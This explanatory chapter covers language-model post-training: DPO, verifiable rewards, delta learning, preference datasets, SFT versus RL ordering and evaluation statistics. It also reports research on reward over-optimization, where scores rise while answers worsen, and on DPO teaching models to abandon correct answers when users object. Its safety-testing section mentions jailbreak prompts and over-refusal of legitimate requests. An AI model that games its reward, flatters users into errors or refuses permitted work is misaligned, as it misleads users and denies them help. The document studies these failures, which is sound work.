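$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

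In the earlier preference pair, an answer of 102 for 17 times 6 is preferred to one that confirms 112. If the starting model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.40, and partway through training the model gives them 0.74 and 0.02, the logarithms of the ratios of new to starting probability are about +2 and −3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, the sigmoid of the margin is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both ratios were 1, so the margin was 0, the sigmoid 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

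Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model currently orders the pair more badly. In the example, the weight on the update has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RL with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering in single-turn dialogue.

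The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.5, but the model would then have learned to avoid 112 while the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.10 to about 0.04.

### Replacing the judge with a check

For arithmetic, a program can replace the judge by reading the final answer and returning 1 for 102 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program might run a set of unit tests. Developers can use this reward in the RL objective in place of the reward model's score, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Both Tülu 3 and the later Olmo 3 use it after DPO.

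Checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then use the poem that follows the constraint as the preferred answer.

A confident tone can't raise the score a program gives, but the program rewards only what it checks. For the invoice with 17 items at 6 dollars each, it could check that the total was 102 dollars, but not whether the model explained the correction politely.

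### Learning from two mediocre answers

Geng and colleagues studied whether a model can learn from answers no better than its own. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, can be enough to improve a model even when fine-tuning on the better answer would make the model worse.

In one experiment, researchers filtered UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, so that every answer came from a model weaker than the Llama 3 models they were training. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the original model with DPO on the same answers, paired with their worse alternatives, raised its average from 63.9 to 64.5.

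A simpler experiment isolates the effect. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the labels reduced the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged from the original. The pairs taught the model whether to use more or fewer headings, but not when to stop. The lack of a limit helps when the pairs favor better mathematics, but here it ruined the answers.

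Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on the fine-tuned checkpoint that the Tülu 3 team had used to make its 8-billion-parameter model. The original preference data used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected ones, without a judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When they later asked GPT-4o to judge the pairs, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

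They explain the result with a proof for a much simpler model, a logistic regression classifier with two teachers. Each teacher's labels combine some truth with that teacher's own errors. Subtracting the weaker teacher's signal from the stronger one's leaves a signal that points toward the truth. In a model with many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's, so the teachers' errors do little damage unless training continues too long.

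In the multiplication example, both answers might wrongly give 17 times 6 as 112, while only one shows its working. Preferring that answer could still teach the model to show its working, but it wouldn't teach the model to correct the result.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger delta improved results only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale. Preferred answers from a model much weaker than the one in training helped less than expected from the delta alone. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made the trained model worse. During that training, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

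### Comparing preference datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public preference datasets. The researchers trained eight models on them with DPO, kept the training settings fixed, and tested the results on 14 benchmarks. They also built their own mixture, UltraMix. The averages below are for two of the models, both previously fine-tuned on Tülu 3's demonstrations.

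| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The averages hide some large trade-offs. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 55.0 to 45.1.

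Djuhera and colleagues also scored every answer with an independent reward model. In every dataset except the code one, it rated the preferred answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Not all the other pairs are mislabeled, since the reward model can also be wrong and some pairs contain nearly identical answers. In HelpSteer, the two answers' scores were often so close that the pair provided little training signal.

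The team built UltraMix by keeping pairs with clear prompts whose order matched the reward model's scores. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, did worse than TuluDPO at following instructions because the filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information. The team added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 more for information seeking and reasoning, even though some of these had weaker prompts. The final set was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and had the highest average for all eight models. But the team revised the recipe after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so UltraMix's lead may be smaller on new tests.

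### When a score stops tracking quality

A reward model only approximates what people want, so when developers optimize a language model too strongly against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimization. Bai and colleagues saw it when they trained a model for too long against their AI labels. The model became too harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

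Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized against these, either with RL or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. As the model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

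$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the drift penalty. For best-of-$n$, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where no improvement remains.

Random errors in the reward model explain part of this. When developers pick the highest-scoring answer from many, they select partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to raise the score. But Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary random noise alone would slow the improvement, not reverse it. A falling gold score must have another cause, such as a kind of answer the reward model consistently overrates.

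Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, as stopping early would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The team warned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

DPO has the same weakness even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for RL also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

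More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data allows a model to drift. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

A larger drift allowance helps up to $\ln M$, beyond which further drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on improvement by only about a tenth. The formula closely fitted the experiments ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99), in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of running RL, so the exact allowance may differ with RL.

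### Length and agreement

Judges also have preferences that developers don't want the model to learn. Lambert lists a liking for long answers, particular formatting and strong openings. Developers can measure and correct for length and formatting fairly easily. Sycophancy is harder to correct for because annotation guidelines seldom mention it. One open question is whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may favor an answer that agrees with them.

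In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues reported a different route to sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 different objections, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and it stayed at about 32% through RL with verifiable rewards.

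The type of pair made a large difference. Olmo 3's preference data contained 125,000 delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When the team reversed the labels on the delta learning pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

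Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The trained model apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. In 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate ($R^2 = 0.76$).

The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A judge's preference for agreement therefore doesn't explain the increase. Removing the 60,000 most suspect pairs didn't help, which suggests that a weak signal is spread across the whole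 dataset.

Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from contrasting them with the rejected answers. The team found the same pattern in Tülu 3, where the rate fell slightly during the original DPO stage, which used GPT-judged pairs, but more than doubled when they replaced the answers with delta learning pairs.

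The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation. It also counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so some of the increase may come from models becoming more likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Blank and colleagues recommend taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool of models. This brings back the judging that delta learning avoids.

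## Whether demonstrations and preferences can replace each other

Delta learning doesn't need a judge, but Geng and colleagues' full-scale test still started from a checkpoint trained on demonstrations. Most recipes also put demonstrations before preferences. Lambert and Timbers show that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both go from SFT to DPO to RL with verifiable rewards. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment. Developers can skip a stage only if something else teaches what that stage would have taught.

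### Why demonstrations usually come first

RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, but the model has to produce such an answer before training can reinforce it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and developers sample eight answers to each prompt. The chance that at least one of the eight is correct is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^8 \approx 0.0008$$

So about one prompt in 1,250 yields at least one correct answer, and the rest yield eight wrong ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the average reward of its group. When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, their rewards are equal and every signal is zero.

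*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Paradigma trained a mathematics model with one billion parameters. Paradigma discarded every group of answers to the same problem that was all right or all wrong, and favored problems that the model solved about half the time. The first RL run sampled eight answers to each of 704 problems at a time. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, the chance of getting even one correct answer among those 5,632 would be only 43%.

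If demonstrations first raise the success rate to 5%, about 34% of prompts yield at least one correct answer, which RL can reinforce. Verma therefore recommends starting with SFT, and giving partial credit for incomplete solutions if the reward is still zero.

The argument for replacing demonstrations with preference tuning is weaker. If a model has never learned the syntax of a tool call, an annotator can say which of its two broken calls is closer to working, but neither shows a valid one. Developers could instead use a demonstration as the preferred answer and one of the model's own attempts as the rejected one. DPO would then raise the demonstration's probability relative to the attempt's, but its loss can fall even if both become less likely. SFT directly raises the demonstration's probability, so it is a safer way to teach the model something new.

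### Where the methods coincide

In some cases, RL and SFT amount to the same thing. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and developers use the simplest RL algorithm, REINFORCE, without subtracting an average. Prignano and colleagues show that the update is then

$$\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in C} \nabla \ln \pi(o_i \mid q_i)$$

where $B$ is the batch of answers, $C$ the correct ones among them, and $\nabla \ln \pi(o_i \mid q_i)$ the direction that makes answer $o_i$ to question $q_i$ more likely. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers gives an update in the same direction. Subtracting the group's average changes the individual weights. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Averaged over many samples, the direction stays the same, but the updates are less noisy. What separates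 this kind of RL from SFT is therefore mainly that the model keeps writing new training answers as it improves.

Demonstrations can also serve as preference data. The SPIN method treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a linear version of SPIN makes the same update as SFT on average. The term for the rejected answers averages to zero because the model's probabilities add to one. Since relabeling demonstrations this way adds no information, a preference stage needs judgments that the demonstrations don't already contain.

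### Why a reward model should help

Swamy and colleagues mainly address the related question of how training a language model directly on preference pairs compares with training it through a reward model. Both methods start from the same human judgments. The reward model can lose information about those judgments but cannot add any, and the answers it scores contain no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution each time.

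In practice, training a reward model first works better than using DPO directly on the preference pairs. The team trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize posts, starting every run from an SFT checkpoint and using the same DPO settings. One version used the original preference pairs for DPO. In the other, a reward model trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO used the best and the worst. The second version's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was about the same regardless of how much preference data the team used. Training on new summaries ranked by the reward model also improved a model that had already gone through DPO on the original pairs.

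Extra training could not explain the gap, because both versions took the same number of training steps. If the sampled summaries had simply made learning easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the cause is a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route requires knowing only that it must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and further training then searches for answers that satisfy it. Direct training must use the same pairs to teach the language model the equivalent of every turn. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the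 language model picked out good summaries about as well as reward models as large as the language model.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. In the other, it disappeared completely. That test scored a summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model for this score would need to have learned the reference summaries, and a model that had learned them could simply write them out.

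These successful predictions support the explanation, but only for summarization with fairly small models. Both versions started from SFT, so the experiment cannot show that preferences can replace demonstrations. The puzzle doesn't arise when rewards come from a mechanical check, such as using a calculator to mark a new answer right or wrong, because the result is a fact that was in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pairs.

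### RL against more fine-tuning

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. They then compared more SFT with RL that used a mechanical check, giving each the same amount of additional computation.

In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly right". The team also changed what the model saw, training it on black cards and testing it on red ones, or training it in New York and testing it in other cities. The table gives the percentage scores under these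 changed conditions.

| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards as text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (cards as images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words (scenes as text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words (scenes as images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all. But the title claims more than the card results support, because RL gained only 3 to 3.5 percentage points with new card values. The damage from more SFT is clearer than the benefit of RL. All the demonstrations used one rule, and a model can imitate them perfectly while ignoring the rule in the prompt. RL also used only one rule, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. The RL setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from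 the checker, which made a large difference. For cards presented as text, RL improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one checking step and by 5.99 points with ten, using the same computation.

Better demonstrations may also close part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to do this, and cites evidence that small models can reason better after SFT on another model's answers than after RL. The strong mathematics results of the OpenThoughts model, which was trained on 1.2 million demonstrations, also suggest that better demonstrations help. SFT on a narrow set of demonstrations seems to encourage memorization much more than SFT on a large and varied one.

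Chu and colleagues found that RL still needed SFT on the card task. Without it, every RL run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule. A checkpoint can therefore perform well on the demonstrated task and still be a poor starting point for RL.

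In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model loses fewer of its earlier abilities when it learns a new task through on-policy RL than through SFT, because RL tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model sometimes answers 17 times 6 with "102" and sometimes with "The answer is 102". RL can reward both answers, while demonstrations in an unfamiliar style train the model to produce text it would rarely have written.

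If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, demonstrations that resemble the model's own answers should also cause less forgetting, and RL that moves the model far should cause more. InstructGPT did worse on some benchmarks after RL, so using RL may not be enough to prevent forgetting, although that RL used a learned reward model rather than a mechanical check.

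### The contribution of each stage

Developers can test the usual order of training stages by evaluating the model after each one, since a later stage doesn't necessarily fix a problem that appeared in an earlier one. In Blank and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3, RL with verifiable rewards did not undo the increase in sycophancy that came with DPO.

Prignano and colleagues published scores for every stage of Limite. They first trained the base model on 5.5 million solutions from a larger model, VibeThinker-3B, using both the text and the probabilities VibeThinker-3B gave each token. They then applied DPO on the mathematics part of Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, followed by two RL runs, a short SFT stage and a third RL run. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks under two limits on answer length. The last column gives the average answer length under the higher limit.

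| Stage | Score, limit of 61,440 tokens | Score, limit of 126,976 tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the larger model's solutions | 56.3 | 57.9 | 36,500 |
| DPO | 56.0 | 65.7 | 47,200 |
| First RL run | 64.4 | 65.1 | 28,700 |
| Second RL run | 64.2 | 63.9 | 25,700 |
| SFT | about 66.6 | 70.0 | 34,800 |
| Third RL run | – | 72.8 | 48,700 |

DPO seems useless under the lower length limit, where the first RL run adds 8 points, but under the higher limit DPO adds 8 points and the RL run adds nothing. This is because DPO made the answers longer, and many of them probably hit the lower limit before reaching a result. The RL run used the lower limit and taught the model to finish sooner. Both stages were useful, but testing with only one limit would have made one of them look like a waste.

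### A preference stage that added nothing

Preference tuning brought no overall improvement in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026). The team trained Qwen3-4B as a shopping agent that searches a product catalog and recommends an item meeting the user's requirements on price, shipping and features. Most of the demonstrations came from an online competition between shopping agents, and the team later added others from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

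After SFT, the agent succeeded on 32 of 75 test problems (42.7%). The team then used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of from comparisons between two. The agent again succeeded on 32 problems, doing slightly better on those with vouchers and slightly worse on ordinary product searches. A second attempt, with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model and two passes through the data, reduced the success rate to 35.1%. The team kept the SFT checkpoint.

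The labels may explain the result, because they came from a mechanical check of the Sonnet attempts that had also supplied the demonstrations for the previous stage. The failed attempts were new to the agent, but they contained Sonnet's mistakes, which may differ from those of a much smaller model. Nobody compared the agent's own answers. The test is also too small to rule out a real change of a few points. The experiment shows that a team can add preference tuning in a reasonable way without a measurable gain, but it does not show that preference tuning is useless for agents.

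### Skipping SFT, or moving it to the end

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known exception to the usual order. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained this model from a base model using GRPO without SFT, and that the model had learned to reason. Chu and colleagues see no contradiction with their own failed runs, because DeepSeek started from a different base model.

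The base model may matter because of how often it already succeeds. The base version of Limite solved 17% of the problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, when given a prompt with four worked examples and the opening of a reasoning section. If every problem had that success rate, 77% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer. Limite's developers had prepared it for this, since 46% of its pretraining mixture was questions with answers. A model like that can skip the SFT stage, but it has still learned from worked examples.

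DeepSeek restored a small SFT stage when it built R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. A reward for the correct final answer does not discourage either fault. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT, then RL for reasoning, then SFT again on good answers selected by rejection sampling, and then more RL. Lambert and Timbers describe SFT in this recipe as distilling and refining what RL has found.

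Another reason Limite's developers used SFT after RL was that the reward had stopped rising by the end of the second RL run, and the model was still weak in particular areas of mathematics. Prignano and colleagues believe that RL mostly reinforces what a model can already do, so they had larger Qwen models write demonstration solutions to problems in those areas. They mixed these with proofs and with Limite's own solutions, which kept the model from drifting too far. They also averaged the model's parameters from before and after SFT, since SFT can disturb what a model has learned through RL.

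The average score rose by about 6 points under the higher token limit. But this stage also taught the model to give longer answers, and under the lower limit the estimated gain was only about 2.4 points. The team did not try the same steps without the new demonstrations, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the demonstrations.

### One objective for both

Some methods combine the two kinds of learning in a single objective. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses one for questions with a known reference answer. The model writes its own reasoning $z$ in response to a prompt $p$, and training maximizes the average log-probability it then gives to the reference answer $a^*$. The update is

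$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\,\ln \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\,\nabla \ln \pi(z \mid p) \;+\; \nabla \ln \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\,\bigr]$$

The first term uses RL to reinforce reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. The second is SFT on the reference answer, with the model's own reasoning as context. The method needs neither a demonstration of the reasoning nor a program to check the result.

The logarithm matters when the model starts out badly, because it keeps the SFT term at full strength. A related method, VeriFree, uses the probability itself as the reward. The same calculation then multiplies both terms by $\pi(a^* \mid p, z)$ and removes the logarithm from the first. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of one in a billion, the update almost disappears, as in ordinary RL without any successes.

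A combined objective merges the stages but still needs both kinds of data, a reference answer that someone supplies and reasoning that the model generates itself. It works better for questions with short, definite answers than for requests for a poem or advice, where a good answer may share few words with the reference.

### Choosing the next stage

The best order depends on what the current checkpoint can do, which developers can measure before choosing. One way is to compare pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@8, the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts. After SFT, the shopping agent's pass@1 was 34.8% and its pass@8 was 53.3%.

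If pass@8 is close to zero, RL on the same problems will mostly waste computation. Demonstrations are then the natural choice, though easier problems or partial credit may also help. Demonstrations are also worth using when the output needs an exact format, or when RL has stopped improving the model in areas where a stronger model or a person can supply good solutions.

If pass@8 is well above pass@1, the model can already find many answers that it doesn't give reliably, so RL has room to improve it. But the reward also has to guide the model toward those answers. When Bansal and colleagues rewarded the shopping agent only for successful purchases, it did not improve. They then also gave credit for each step that matched Sonnet's. Over 20 training steps, the average score for meeting the user's requirements rose from 0.02 to 0.42, and the agent stopped inventing product numbers, but it never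 found exactly the right product. The same kind of model has gained from RL elsewhere. The shopping benchmark's developers reported a rise from 43.6% after SFT to 48.7% after GRPO.

Preference tuning is most useful when no program can check the answer and people or models can recognize a better answer more easily than they can write one. The preference pairs also have to contain information that the demonstrations lacked, such as a comparison between two answers from the current model. If a program can check the whole answer, there is less reason to add a separate preference stage, although DPO helped Limite on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

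## Evaluation during development

Bansal and colleagues dropped preference tuning from their shopping agent's training because it did not improve results on 75 test problems. Developers make many such decisions, and what they need from a test depends on the decision.

To choose between data mixtures, developers need a test that ranks the resulting models correctly, even if its questions are harder or stranger than anything users ask. To catch regressions between checkpoints, they need to run the same tests of many skills throughout the project, because training can damage a skill that nobody meant to change, as it did with InstructGPT's reading comprehension. To estimate behavior after release, they need cases that resemble real use and were not used in developing the model.

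OpenAI uses fixed safety tests to compare model generations, catch regressions and check whether fixes worked, according to a December 2026 news report by РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. These tests cover only known problems in selected settings, so OpenAI also monitors real use and has other models search for failures.

### Benchmarks, people and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks for different skills. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the suite of twelve benchmarks that the Allen Institute for AI used while developing its Tülu 3 models, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, following instructions, chat and safety. A program can score most of these benchmarks by comparing final answers or running code, but it can miss answers in an unexpected format. On MATH, a set of competition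 problems, models often ignored the required format. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points, more than many changes to training data do.

Tasks such as writing a letter or a summary have no single correct answer, and having people compare answers from every checkpoint would cost too much. Developers therefore often use a model as the judge and check its verdicts against gold labels from people they trust.

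The Tülu 3 team collected four human judgments on each pair of answers, drawn from 16 models, and compared several automatic methods with the majority verdict. Llama 3.1 70B was the best judge they tried. Giving it a human-written reference answer improved its judgments on seven kinds of task, but not on brainstorming or summarizing. For open factual questions and fact checking, the team measured each answer's similarity to the reference instead of using the judge. The combined method agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67%), so it can serve as an additional annotator but can't settle cases on which people disagree.

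A judge's errors can also distort a failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is 6%, the judge will report

$$0.06 \times 0.90 + 0.94 \times 0.05 = 0.101$$

or about 10%, and nearly half of the answers it flags will be acceptable. A team that has measured both error rates on gold labels can correct the result:

$$\frac{0.101 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.06$$

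The correction fails if the judge treats two checkpoints differently, for example by scoring one higher because its answers are longer. Teams therefore need to repeat the check when the model's style changes.

### Failures and over-refusals

The easiest way to lower a model's failure rate on harmful requests is to make it refuse more often, but this also increases over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging on legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the 321 HarmBench prompts that the Tülu 3 team used, because all of them are harmful. It would score only 44% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

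The safety scores of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model show why developers need both kinds of prompt. Do-Anything-Now consists of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Test (% handled correctly) | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

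Later training made the model much easier to jailbreak, but its XSTest score rose. It may have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may just have refused less. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of prompt can't show which happened, so a team should report the failure rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless ones separately, and compare both with the previous checkpoint's rates.

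### Thirty failures in 500 cases

Suppose a checkpoint fails 30 of 500 test cases, so its observed failure rate $p$ is 6%. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary from one random sample of $n$ cases to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500}} \approx 0.011$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from roughly 4% to 8%. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent; ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions.

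Suppose a checkpoint fails 30 of 500 test cases, or 6%, and a new checkpoint fails 20 of 500, or 4%. If the team tested them on different sets of cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. The new checkpoint may be better, but these results don't establish that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 4%, the team would need about 1,900 cases for each checkpoint.

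Testing both checkpoints on the same 500 cases can give a clearer answer without adding test cases. Suppose both fail the same 18 cases, the old checkpoint fails 12 that the new one passes, and the new one fails 2 that the old one passes. The totals are still 30 and 20 failures. Both checkpoints get the same result on 486 cases, so the comparison depends on the other 14, of which the new checkpoint passes 12 and the old one passes 2. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of these 14 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

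If $b$ is the number of cases that only the old checkpoint fails and $c$ the number that only the new one fails, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 12$ and $c = 2$, this is 0.7 percentage points, about half the earlier figure. The interval for the improvement runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If the checkpoints shared only 5 failures, the split would be 25 to 15, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

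The comparison also lets the team read the two new failures, which may be worse than the twelve the new checkpoint fixed. If the model samples its answers at random, some cases will change from pass to fail even when the model hasn't changed, so averaging over several answers per case helps.

### Tests that guide training

Suppose a team makes 20 checkpoints, all with a true failure rate of 6%, and chance affects each one's test result independently. The lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 4%. If the team picks the checkpoint with that result and reports its score, it will announce an improvement that is only due to chance, even though it never trained on the test.

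Repeated use of a benchmark also affects the choice of training data, because the team keeps any mixture that raises the score, even if it only taught the model to handle that benchmark's format. Developers therefore use a development set while they are still making choices and a separate held-out set to check the result. If they change the model because of a held-out score and test it on that set again, the set has become part of development too.

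The Tülu 3 team divided its evaluations this way in 2024. For most skills in the development suite, it designed a separate benchmark that stayed unseen during development, then used these unseen benchmarks to check which of its decisions generalized. On average they did, since scores rose on both suites between SFT and the final 8-billion-parameter model. The development average rose from 64.9 to 68.8 and the unseen average from 29.9 to 32.4.

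Some individual choices had not generalized to new tests. IFEval measures whether a model obeys 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team's training mixture included "persona" data, which are synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented characters. Leaving this data out reduced the SFT model's IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, but on IFEval-OOD, a new test with 52 other constraints, the score only changed from 17.6 to 18.0. The data had mainly taught the model to follow the kinds of instruction in IFEval.

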